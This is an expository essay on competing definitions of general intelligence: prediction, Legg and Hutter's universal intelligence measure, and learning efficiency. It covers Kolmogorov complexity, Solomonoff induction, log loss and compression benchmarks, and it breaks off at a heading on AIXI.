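# Defining general intelligence: predictive accuracy, universal intelligence and efficiency in learning causes

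## What a definition of general intelligence is for

General intelligence is the ability of a person, animal or machine to do well at many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists have tried to define and measure it for more than a century. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) need a definition that also fits machines, and they have not agreed on one.

Two tide forecasters illustrate the disagreement. One is a table of the times and heights of high water at a harbour for every day of the coming year. The other is a program that has learned from past readings how the positions of the moon and sun drive the tides, and calculates each tide from those positions. Their forecasts for the coming year are equally accurate, but the program can also forecast the year after, for which the table has no entries. Are the table and the program equally intelligent?

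Intelligence can be defined as predictive accuracy, meaning how close a system's forecasts come to what then happens. Defenders of this definition argue that planning and choosing well both depend on foresight. But they have to rate the tide table and the program as equal on this year's tides, and can distinguish between them only by asking for more forecasts.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists, define intelligence as how well an agent achieves goals across all environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Neither tide forecaster would score highly, because each does only one job.

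François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what its builders put in and how much experience it has had. On this view, the accuracy of a system's forecasts matters less than what the system needed to reach it. Under a related definition, a system is more intelligent if it needs fewer observations to learn what causes what. Such a system could also forecast the effect of a change nobody has made yet, such as a barrier across the harbour mouth.

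### Why the choice matters

Wang (2019) argued in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that a definition steers the research that follows from it. Wang separates dictionary definitions, which summarise how people use a word, from working definitions, which set the aim of a research project. The dictionary definition of AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing. That helps a conference reviewer decide whether a submission belongs, but it gives a project no direction. Wang also describes projects in which different design decisions follow different ideas of intelligence, and no technical repair can save such a project if those ideas are incompatible.

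Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace the same influence through current work. They call researchers "realists" if they take intelligence to be a single capacity by which all systems can be compared, and "pluralists" if they take it to be many capacities, each specific to its setting. Realists tend to build general-purpose models and to combine results from many domains into one score. Pluralists prefer specialised models and a separate test for each ability.

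The two camps also interpret the same evidence differently. In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues saw the language model GPT-4's competence in many fields as a sign of an early, incomplete general intelligence. Two years earlier, Melanie Mitchell had argued that progress on narrow tasks does not necessarily lead to general intelligence. She borrowed an engineer's comparison to the claim that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

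Pluralism calls into question any attempt to define general intelligence. Desert ants find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. This method suits featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. Pluralists infer that there is no best navigator, and no common scale on which to place ants and people. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if every strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. The definitions above all assume some common scale but differ over what it should measure.

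Public claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI) are hard to judge because the term has no agreed definition. In September 2026, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI had just released (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought AGI was here. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold.

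Naming a criterion for general intelligence shows what the dispute is about but does not end it. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed two researchers with different criteria. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google judges by breadth. He holds that AGI came with the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, judges by how efficiently a system learns. He expects a truly intelligent system to have read far less than a human being and to learn much better.

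### Carnap's four requirements

In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap addressed a similar confusion over the word "probability". Some people used it for the degree to which evidence confirms a claim, others for how often an event occurs in the long run, and each side faulted the other's definition. Carnap treated the problem as one of explication, which means replacing a loose everyday concept with an exact one that is useful to science. As Chen (2026) explains in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Carnap thought we should ask whether an explication is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than another, rather than whether it is right. He required an explication to be similar to ordinary use, exact, fruitful and simple. Wang applied these four requirements to intelligence, and Chen later used them to grade six definitions.

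A definition can be similar to ordinary usage without matching it exactly. Zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, against ordinary usage, and gained a more useful concept that still covers most of what people had called fish. Chen's example of a definition that is not similar enough is intelligence as the time taken to run 100 metres. Wang derives limits on how narrow or broad a definition can be. It must apply to an average human being, and it must not depend on human biology or history, because that would rule out intelligent machines by definition. It must also exclude some things, such as a program that sorts a list, which most people do not think is intelligent.

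Wang excludes terms such as "mind" and "thinking" unless an author defines them first, because he wants to be exact. He prefers formal definitions but does not expect them to settle everything. Mathematicians have completely fixed the axioms of probability, for example, but people still argue about how to apply them. Chen adds that comparing humans with machines raises its own problem, because the same word may mean different things for each. An engineer can add memory to a computer, but nobody can add memory to a person in the same sense.

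Carnap called a concept fruitful if it helps scientists state many general laws, as temperature does. Wang wants a definition to guide people building a system, including on which features of human intelligence the system needs. Chen asks whether researchers can test for the property at reasonable cost, and whether a system that does better in the test also tends to do better in similar situations outside it. IQ scores predict how people do in such situations fairly well. They are much less reliable for machines, because engineers can build a system for IQ problems alone, and some have.

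Simplicity comes last, and Carnap wanted only as much of it as the other three criteria allow. Wang values it because a simpler concept is easier to use. Whether simpler hypotheses about the world are more likely to be true is a separate question, and some of the rival definitions depend on the answer.

The requirements conflict. The speed at which someone solves a thousand equations is an exact and simple measure, but hardly anyone would say that is what they mean by intelligence. Each researcher has to decide how much weight to give each requirement, and Wang concedes that this choice is subjective. The method can therefore show which requirements a definition meets poorly, but two careful people may still rank the candidate definitions differently.

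Chen's grades illustrate this. He rates prediction as highly fruitful, because anyone can check a forecast against the outcome, but weak on similarity, because a weather-forecasting system would count as intelligent. (His remedy is to add the ability to benefit from one's predictions.) He marks down learning efficiency because studies find that children learn better than adults, which would mean that intelligence declines with age, contrary to what people ordinarily suppose. This second verdict is open to challenge, because the ordinary use of "intelligence" may cover both fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, and crystallised intelligence, or accumulated knowledge. Psychologists distinguish the two and find that the fluid kind declines over adult life.

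### What some seventy definitions have in common

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered 70-odd definitions from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers. They found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's ability to succeed at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these into an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They had published a mathematical version the year before.

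The collection supports this reading less evenly than the summary suggests. Of the eighteen definitions from dictionaries and other collective sources, twelve contain the word "learn" or "learning" and none contains the word "goal". Half of the eighteen from AI researchers mention goals, including Legg and Hutter's own. Legg and Hutter argue that their definition implies learning, since an agent could not succeed in a wide range of environments without it. That is reasonable if the range is wide enough. But their definition treats learning as a means to success, whereas Chollet and others want to measure how efficiently a system learns.

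### Skill and the ability to acquire skill

One entry in the collection, from the psychologist Herbert Woodrow, defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Suppose two chess players win equally often, one after ten years of study and the other after three months. They have the same skill, but most people would call the second the quicker learner and expect more of her at an unfamiliar game. The gap between skill and learning ability can be even wider in machines, because a designer can raise a program's skill by writing in expert rules or supplying more examples, without making it any better at learning.

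Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yann LeCun disagreed along these lines in November 2026. A mathematician at Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, made with the company's model Claude. According to Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, nobody had yet checked the proof. Musk took it as a sign that superintelligence, meaning intelligence beyond the human level, had arrived. LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while billions of hours of training data had still not produced fully autonomous driving. A reader quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) objected that the 17-year-old had, technically, had 17 years of training.

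Anyone who measures the acquisition of skill has to account for what the learner brought to the task. This includes priors, which are the knowledge built into a system before it meets a task, and earlier experience. They also have to choose what to measure learning against, such as time or the number of observations. Chen objects that AI systems can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time and would therefore outrank people as learners. This is true of learning per hour, but the order may well be reversed for sample efficiency, which is how few observations or trials a learner needs to reach a given level. Chen's other objection is harder to answer. One student may learn fast up to 90 per cent mastery and then slow down, while another starts slowly and overtakes her near the end, so which of them is more efficient depends on the level of mastery chosen.

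### Agents, environments and forecasts

The formal definitions share a few terms. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program playing a video game. The environment is whatever receives those actions and responds, in this case the game. At each step the agent acts, for instance by pressing a button, and the environment returns an observation (the next image on the screen) and a reward (the points just won or lost). The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over time. These terms apply widely because they don't depend on what the agent is made of.

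Wang describes an agent by its sequences of inputs, internal states and outputs. When the tide table and the tide program are used to answer the same questions for a year, their inputs and outputs match, and only their internal states differ. To distinguish them by behaviour alone, a definition must include a wider range of questions.

A forecaster is an agent whose actions are its forecasts. A probability forecast gives each possible outcome a number, such as 70 per cent for rain tomorrow and 30 per cent for a dry day, so we can reward a forecaster for justified confidence and penalise it for confidence in the wrong outcome. An agent generalises if it performs correctly on cases it did not learn from. The tide program generalises if it learns from past years' readings and predicts next year's tides correctly.

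### Program length and Kolmogorov complexity

Several of the definitions also need a measure of how simple something is. The usual one comes from the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who worked on it in the 1960s, as did Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently. Take any string of symbols, say a million binary digits. Its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints exactly that string and stops:

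K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here x is the string, p is a program, |p| is its length in bits, and U is the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs.

If the million digits are 01 repeated half a million times, a one-line program that prints "01" 500,000 times can produce them. For a string from a million coin tosses, the shortest program is almost certainly little more than the string itself with an instruction to print it. Counting shows why. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than n bits, so at least one string of every length has no program shorter than itself. By the same count, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Some strings that look random do have short programs, such as the binary digits of π.

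No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of every string x. Suppose one existed and was a few thousand bits long. A slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. Anyone who uses Kolmogorov complexity in practice therefore has to approximate it, and the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit.

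Program length separates the two tide forecasters where a year of forecasts could not. A table for a hundred years is about a hundred times as long as a table for one, whereas the program that calculates tides stays almost the same length however many years it covers. The comparison does depend on the reference machine. A computer with this year's table wired into it could print the table from a program of a single bit. Kolmogorov's answer was that for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c, the same for all strings, such that

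K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

because U can run any program written for V once it has a translator, and c is the length of the translator. For strings much longer than c the choice of machine makes little difference. For short strings it can reverse the order of which is simpler, and nothing in the mathematics picks out one machine as the right one.

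## Intelligence as accurate prediction

In 2022, Trond Tjøstheim and Andreas Stephens of Lund University proposed that intelligence in nature can be approximated as accurate prediction. They also proposed that general intelligence is roughly the ability to carry accurate predictions from one context to another, by recognising a pattern and leaving out the details of where the animal learned it. To this they add the ability to transform and compare things in the mind, as when someone imagines turning a sofa round before trying to get it through a door.

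### Why slow animals have to predict

An animal's senses, nerves and muscles take time to work. It can react to slow changes in its surroundings as they come, but when things change faster than it can sense and respond, it will always be late unless it acts on what is about to happen. An anti-aircraft gunner has the same problem and solves it by aiming where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. A lion chasing an antelope has to do something similar, and a lion that predicts better eats more often. Tjøstheim and Stephens conclude that natural selection favours accurate prediction wherever an animal's surroundings change faster than it can react.

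They also argue that foresight helps animals deal with obstacles, because an animal that can foresee the result of an action saves the energy and avoids the danger of trying it. Getting past a felled tree takes little foresight, because the animal can jump over it or walk round it. Catching prey takes much more, because prey species evolve to dodge unpredictably. Their predators must either predict better or hunt in a way that needs less prediction, as lions do when they surround a herd.

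Tjøstheim and Stephens divide accuracy into trueness and precision. A predator's expectation of prey at a waterhole is true if prey turns up, and precise if it specifies the species and the time of day. Applying a prediction in a new context makes it somewhat less precise, because the animal has dropped the details that made it exact. They argue that a rough prediction is still better than trial and error.

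The main illustration of the Lund view is a 2016 comparison of town and country finches. The town birds were better at solving problems and at reversal learning, which means giving up a learned rule when the rewards change, for instance when food moves from a yellow dish to a green one. On the Lund view, both kinds of finch are intelligent because both predict their own surroundings well enough to live there, but the town birds have more general intelligence because traffic, pedestrians and building work keep changing the conditions under which they find food. This reading is plausible, but the experimenters measured the birds' behaviour, and a bird might also do well at reversal learning because it is bolder or less fixed in its habits.

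*Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders, shows that an animal's predictions can be very accurate without being very general. It plucks its prey's web in varying rhythms until one works, and it can plan a detour to prey it can no longer see. Yet biologists have found little evidence that it relies on learning. Tjøstheim and Stephens rate its intelligence as high for a spider but narrow.

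These arguments explain why evolution produces good predictors, but they do not establish that intelligence consists in prediction, since evolution has produced other useful traits, such as strong jaws, for similar reasons. Tjøstheim and Stephens present their theses as approximations and list what the theses leave out, including self-control, motivation, creativity and the skill to act on a forecast.

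*Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025), a later revision, describes intelligent behaviour as adaptive control, which organisms achieve by predicting accurately. Control means keeping something where it needs to be while circumstances change. For example, the brain compares the body's temperature with a set value, and the body shivers or widens its blood vessels to close the gap. The set value resembles a prediction that the body makes come true. An organism can therefore reduce its prediction errors by correcting its predictions or by changing the world to fit them.

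The three researchers state in a shorter paper, *Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction* (2025), that "prediction alone is not sufficient". An organism also has to fit a general idea to the details of a new place, which they call re-concretisation. A crow that hides food under leaves in a forest must find other cover for it beside a river. They think AI systems do this badly because the systems have no bodies, learn from fixed datasets and stop once they have produced an answer. That description fits a chatbot answering a single question better than a program that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. The revision also brings their view closer to Legg and Hutter's, since a creature that predicts well can now count as less intelligent if it acts badly on its predictions.

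### Log loss

Ranking predictors requires a single score that rewards both trueness and precision. This score can't simply be the probability each predictor gave to what happened, because that would reward exaggeration, as the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose you think there is an 80 per cent chance of rain. If you say so, your expected score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If you claim to be certain of rain, your expected score rises to 0.8.

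Log loss removes the incentive. It is a penalty, so lower is better:

log loss = −log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to x, the outcome that occurred. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, one bit if it was a half, two bits if it was a quarter, and infinite if the forecaster called the outcome impossible. If the chance of rain is 80 per cent, a forecast of 80 per cent has an expected loss of 0.72 bits. A forecast of 99 per cent raises it to 1.34 bits, because the increase in loss on dry days outweighs the reduction on wet ones. Whatever the true probability is, forecasting that probability gives the lowest expected loss.

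Other scoring rules, including one based on squared errors, also reward honesty. Yudkowsky and Soares favour the logarithm because it gives the same total however we divide the questions. For example, the loss on "wet and windy" equals the loss on "wet" plus the loss on "windy, given that it is wet". We can therefore add up a forecaster's losses over a whole year, or over every word of a book.

### Why a better predictor gives a shorter code

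A lighthouse keeper reports the weather to the mainland every day in binary digits. The four kinds of weather occur with the frequencies shown below. If the keeper didn't know these frequencies, he would treat each kind as equally likely and give them all codes of the same length. If he knew them, he could give the most common weather the shortest code.

| Weather | Frequency | Code if all four seem equally likely | Code if he knows the frequencies |
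|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1/2 | 00 | 0 |
| Breeze | 1/4 | 01 | 10 |
| Storm | 1/8 | 10 | 110 |
| Fog | 1/8 | 11 | 111 |

No codeword in either column is the beginning of another in the same column, so the mainland can always tell where one report ends. The first code uses 2 bits a day. The second averages ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits, which saves 250 bits over a thousand days. The length of each codeword equals the log loss of the forecast behind it. A keeper who had the frequencies backwards, and expected fog half the time, would average 2.625 bits a day, more than a keeper who knew nothing about the frequencies and used the first code.

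In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that no code can beat the average log loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Here that limit is 1.75 bits, provided that one day's weather tells us nothing about the next. Real probabilities are seldom neat fractions such as a quarter, so engineers use arithmetic coding, which encodes a whole message at once and comes within a bit or two of

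total length = Σ −log₂ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where each term is the log loss on symbol xₜ for a predictor that has seen all the symbols before it. The receiver runs the same predictor, decodes the first symbol, uses it to predict the second, and so on to the end.

The conversion also works in reverse. A code that uses three bits for a storm implicitly assigns storms a probability of 2⁻³, or one in eight. Any predictor can therefore be turned into a compressor and vice versa, and improving one improves the other. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* that developers train language models to minimise this same sum over text, so training a model to predict also trains it to compress.

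But the receiver needs a copy of the predictor, so a fair measure of compression has to include the length of the predictor as well as the message. If the keeper had somehow listed next year's weather in advance and sent the mainland a copy, his daily reports could be empty, but the list would be about as long as the reports it replaced.

### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s how an ideal predictor would forecast a sequence of binary digits if it began with no knowledge of where they came from. His method has four steps:

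1. Take as hypotheses all the programs that the reference machine can run.
2. Give each program p a weight of 2⁻|p|, so that each extra bit of length halves the weight. This weighting is the universal prior.
3. As digits arrive, discard every program whose output does not begin with the digits seen so far.
4. Forecast the next digit by comparing the total weight of the surviving programs that print a 1 next with the weight of those that print a 0.

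If M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the string x, the forecast is

M(next digit is 1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x)

where x1 is the string x with a 1 added at the end. Suppose the digits so far are 01010101, a program of 12 bits prints 01 for ever, and a program of 20 bits prints 01010101 and then nothing but ones. Both fit what has happened. The shorter program has 2⁸ = 256 times the weight of the longer, so between the two of them the odds are 256 to 1 that the next digit is 0.

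Solomonoff's method has a guarantee that no other method known at the time could match. The proof is short in the simplest case, where a program of K bits produces the sequence. That program is never wrong, so it is never eliminated, and M(x₁ … xₙ) is at least 2⁻ᴷ for every n. The predictor's total log loss is −log₂ M(x₁ … xₙ), so it is at most K bits over an endless sequence. The predictor loses more than one bit whenever it gives the true digit a probability below one half. If a 1,000-bit program produced the sequence, the predictor will therefore favour the wrong digit fewer than 1,000 times over the whole sequence.

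A similar bound holds when the digits are partly random. Let μₜ be the true probability that digit t is a 1, given the digits before it, and Mₜ the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives it. Then

Σ E[(Mₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ)

up to a constant that depends on the reference machine. E stands for the average over the sequences that might occur, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. An endless sum of squares can stay below a fixed limit only if the terms shrink towards zero, so the predictor's probabilities approach the true ones. It needs no information about the subject, only that some program generates the digits or their probabilities.

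This is the best theoretical support for treating prediction as a general ability, but no computer can run the method. Some programs compute forever without printing another digit, and no procedure can identify all of them, so nobody can calculate the weights exactly. The constant may also be large if the reference machine is poorly suited to the subject. The proof also assumes that the digits do not depend on the forecasts. This is true when forecasting tides, but not when a lion predicts the movements of an antelope that is watching and reacting to it.

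### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a short program we can actually run cannot do nearly as well. This holds even if the program has unlimited time, memory and data, and counts as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes.

The proof is short. Take any predictor that a computer can run. At each step, find out which digit it forecasts and write down the other one. The predictor is wrong every time, yet the program that writes this sequence is hardly longer than the predictor, since it consists of the predictor and an instruction to flip each forecast. So every predictor fails on some sequence about as complex as itself. It follows that a predictor p able to learn all the sequences with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits must satisfy

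K(p) > n − c

for some constant c that does not depend on n or p. Legg also constructed predictors that achieve this with little more than n bits, so the limit is nearly exact. Forecasting in probabilities does not help, because one can write down whichever digit the predictor thinks less likely, and it will then do no better than someone tossing a coin.

The theorem applies to predictors that learn a wide range of sequences. A tiny program that always forecasts 0 can learn a sequence of a million random digits followed by endless zeros. But a predictor that learns every sequence up to a high level of complexity must contain a lot of information. Legg had already allowed it unlimited data from the sequence, so some of that information must have been there from the start. A long program does not necessarily learn many sequences, because it could be a lookup table that forecasts nothing outside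 its entries. At higher levels of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness also limits what mathematicians can prove about such predictors.

Prey dodging a predator are under pressure to produce something like a sequence that contradicts the predator's every forecast. No computable predictor can be the best at everything, so a definition of intelligence as predictive accuracy must specify which predictions count.

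### Whether compression goes with ability

Marcus Hutter has offered prize money for better compression since 2006. The contest's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, argues that anyone can measure a file's size, whereas people disagree about intelligence, and that a program must find the regularities in an encyclopedia to compress it well. Entrants compress a fixed extract from English Wikipedia and must be able to restore it exactly. The extract was 100 megabytes at first and has been a gigabyte since 2020. An entry's total size includes the decompression program, so entrants can't lower it by hiding the text in that program. The total is therefore an upper bound on the extract's Kolmogorov complexity.

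James Bowery, one of the organisers, wrote in *Kaido Orav's fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!* (2024) that the winning programs had predicted the next token since 2006, long before chatbots made the method famous. (A token is a word or part of a word, though these programs use even smaller units.) The best total for the gigabyte was 116.7 million bytes in 2019 and 110.8 million in September 2024. Three more awards in June and July 2026 brought it down to 100.4 million, or about 0.8 bits per byte of text.

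These figures do not clearly show growing intelligence. *The Hutter Prize* (Fraser, 2026) explains that the rules forbid graphics processors, the chips that run most large AI models, and limit memory and time. Entrants can therefore gain by making their programs do more calculation in the time allowed. The developer of *cmix-obias*, a winner in July 2026, lists 15 optimisations that made the program 76 per cent faster and left time for an additional neural network. The extract is also public and never changes, so people can tune a program to it. A contest to predict next year's edits to Wikipedia would better test whether the winners have learned anything general.

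Huang and colleagues measured how well 31 public language models compressed web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers, using roughly 100 million characters of each. They chose recent text to reduce the risk that the models had seen it in training. They compared the results with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits to encode the text scored higher. The relationship was almost linear, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each of the three areas.

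Huang and colleagues measured compression in bits per character because different models split text into different tokens. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) gives this figure as the average log loss per token multiplied by the number of tokens per character. A model with longer tokens can therefore have a higher average loss per token and still compress the text equally well. Huang and colleagues also gave every model the same amount of preceding text, 1,900 tokens, because more context makes prediction easier.

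A correlation of −0.95 is very strong, and it held for models of different sizes from different companies. But all of them had learned by predicting text, and more data and computing power are likely to improve both compression and test scores, so the result does not show that compression produces the ability. Huang and colleagues also left out poorly trained models, whose scores are mostly noise, so the linear relationship they found might be a short stretch of a curve. They tested only base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to answer users. Further training makes a model worse at predicting arbitrary text, and in 2024 many researchers thought it added little to a model's intelligence. It has since produced large gains in mathematics and coding, so a model's compression score may now be a weaker predictor of what the finished system can do.

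The study also did not count the size of the models. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, over a hundred times the size of any of the three texts. Under the rules of the Hutter Prize, it would not have compressed them at all. Huang and colleagues reply that the model's size per character becomes negligible if it compresses enough text. That is reasonable for a study of how well models predict unfamiliar text, but it does not support the idea that intelligence lies in finding short descriptions.

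More direct evidence for that idea comes from the ARC-AGI puzzles. In each one, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, which runs a contest based on these puzzles, gave third place among its 2025 papers to CompressARC, a system by Isaac Liao and colleagues. CompressARC trains a new network on each puzzle, using no other data, by searching for a short description of the grids. It solved between 20 and 34 per cent of the first set of puzzles and about 4 per cent of the harder second set, so searching for a short description can solve some new problems without stored knowledge. The first-placed entry, a small network that repeatedly revises its answer, solved about 45 per cent of the first set and 8 per cent of the second.

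### The dark room

A person in a dark, silent, empty room can predict everything she will see and hear, because there is nothing to see or hear. If intelligence is predictive accuracy, she is perfectly intelligent while she stays there. Critics first used this example against the theory that the brain's basic aim is to minimise prediction error, because a brain with that aim should seek out such a room.

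Defenders of the theory answer that a living body has built-in expectations, such as being warm and fed, which the room will soon fail to meet. Tjøstheim and Stephens also suggest that evolution can give a species a stronger or weaker drive to seek novelty. These replies explain why animals leave the room, but the first treats needs as predictions. A machine without needs could stay in the room indefinitely and predict everything correctly.

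A definition of intelligence based on prediction works better if the agent cannot choose what it predicts. We can ask every system to forecast the same things and credit each with its improvement on a simple baseline. Meteorologists already measure how much a forecast improves on the local averages, because someone who forecasts a dry day in the Sahara every morning will be right more often than the best forecaster in Scotland. In the dark room, the simplest forecast is already perfect, so an agent earns no credit for matching it.

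A baseline corrects for how easy a prediction is, but not for how much it matters. Learning a newspaper's spelling of "per cent" saves a model a fraction of a bit thousands of times, while being able to follow a mathematical proof saves bits only in the few places where the next symbol depends on the reasoning. Total log loss treats both savings alike, and the savings from spelling may well be larger. Solomonoff's prior is a principled way to weight all computable sequences, but the weights depend on the choice of reference machine. Predictive accuracy can measure general intelligence only after someone decides which predictions to include and how much each should count.

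### Acting on a prediction

Chen objects that if intelligence were prediction alone, two people who both expect rain would be equally intelligent, even if only one takes an umbrella and the other gets wet. Chen's "Extended Predictive Hypothesis" therefore adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions. The benefit has to come from the prediction, so staying dry because one happened to be carrying an umbrella does not count.

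Chen calls the second ability gainability and divides it into two parts: thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. If two students are equally good at telling which solutions to a problem will work, the one who thinks of ten is more likely to find an elegant one than the one who thinks of two. He thinks this difference explains why we regard creativity as a sign of intelligence, which accuracy alone does not explain.

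The extension handles the umbrella example but makes the definition harder to apply. Chen says we would still call someone highly intelligent if she predicted poorly but had many ideas for action, yet he gives no rule for weighing one strength against the other. Benefit also depends on factors outside the agent. A prisoner may foresee a storm as clearly as the governor does but be unable to shelter from it. Chen counts only actions an agent can take in its circumstances, so a fair comparison would have to put both people in the same circumstances. He also accepts that benefit is partly subjective, since whether an animal is intelligent to lick its wounds depends on whether the observer believes that licking heals them.

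Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does, which they divide into prediction and steering. Steering means bringing about one outcome rather than another. The stock market predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate. Both do some of the work of intelligence in a narrow field, although their internal workings have almost nothing in common. On this account, a weather-forecasting system predicts but does not steer, so we need not decide whether to call it intelligent.

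They support the division with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. As they summarise it, any agent that pursues its goals without waste behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. (The theorem itself takes the probabilities as given, and Leonard Savage later derived both.) Observation can show that the probabilities are wrong, but not that the utilities are. Excellent predictors of the same events will therefore tend to agree about them, but they may still have opposing goals, as generals on opposite sides of a war do.

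In practice, predicting well also requires the ability to pursue a goal. A physicist who wants to predict how a new material will behave has to design an experiment, build the apparatus and change the plan halfway through if the magnets prove too weak. This weakens the case that intelligence is only prediction, because an agent that could not pursue a goal would predict poorly anything it had to investigate. This objection matters less for a compressor working on a fixed file, which has nothing to investigate beyond the text.

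Steering is harder to score than prediction because the score depends on what the agent wants. If Alice hates pineapple and Bob loves it, ending up with a pineapple pizza means Alice has steered badly but Bob has steered well. An examiner must either know what the agent wants or supply a goal, as Legg and Hutter do by having each environment give rewards.

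## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure

To turn an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" into a number, someone has to decide which environments count, how to score an agent in each one, and how to combine the scores. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, do all of this with a single formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) stands for universal intelligence, π for the agent and μ for an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, here the length of the shortest program that simulates it on the reference machine. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate.

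### The parts of the formula

One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a guessing game. In each round, the player guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins and wins a dollar for a right answer. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right in half the rounds. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and may change the guess. Formally, the game is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of play, and the player is a rule that gives the probability of each guess. The formula uses no other information about the game or the player.

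Which of two agents earns more total reward can depend on how many rounds we count. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 a round from the start, while another earns 0.2 a round for 80 rounds while it explores, and 1.0 a round after that. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36, and the second agent catches up only at round 640. The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward by a fixed factor for each round of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward 100 rounds away keeps less than 1 per cent of its value, so the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead.

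Legg and Hutter reject discounting because any fixed discount factor gives later rewards too little weight for some tasks. They instead admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. Each environment then sets how its rewards are spread over time, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

The sum includes environments that involve chance, as long as a computer can calculate the probabilities. Legg and Hutter leave out the rest, because nobody could use a computer to test an agent in them and most would have no structure to learn. This restriction may matter little, since physicists know of no law of nature that is incomputable in this sense.

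There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter weight them by the universal prior, which halves the weight for each extra bit of program length. They use a reference machine on which no program is the beginning of another, as with the codewords in the lighthouse keeper's code. The weights therefore add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1.

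They justify the preference for simple environments with Occam's razor, the principle that when several hypotheses fit the data we should prefer the simplest. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct. Under the formula, too, an agent that prefers simple explanations will do better on average, because simple environments carry more weight. (A simple environment is not always an easy one. A very complex environment may pay the maximum whatever the agent does.)

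Legg and Hutter check the formula against agents whose ranking seems obvious. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it can only play chess. A simple learner that tracks which action has brought the best rewards after each observation would score higher than Deep Blue. A learner that also considers the previous step would score higher still, and one that plans two steps ahead would score higher than that. Legg and Hutter do not know how a human would score, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses.

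### How AIXI uses prediction to choose actions

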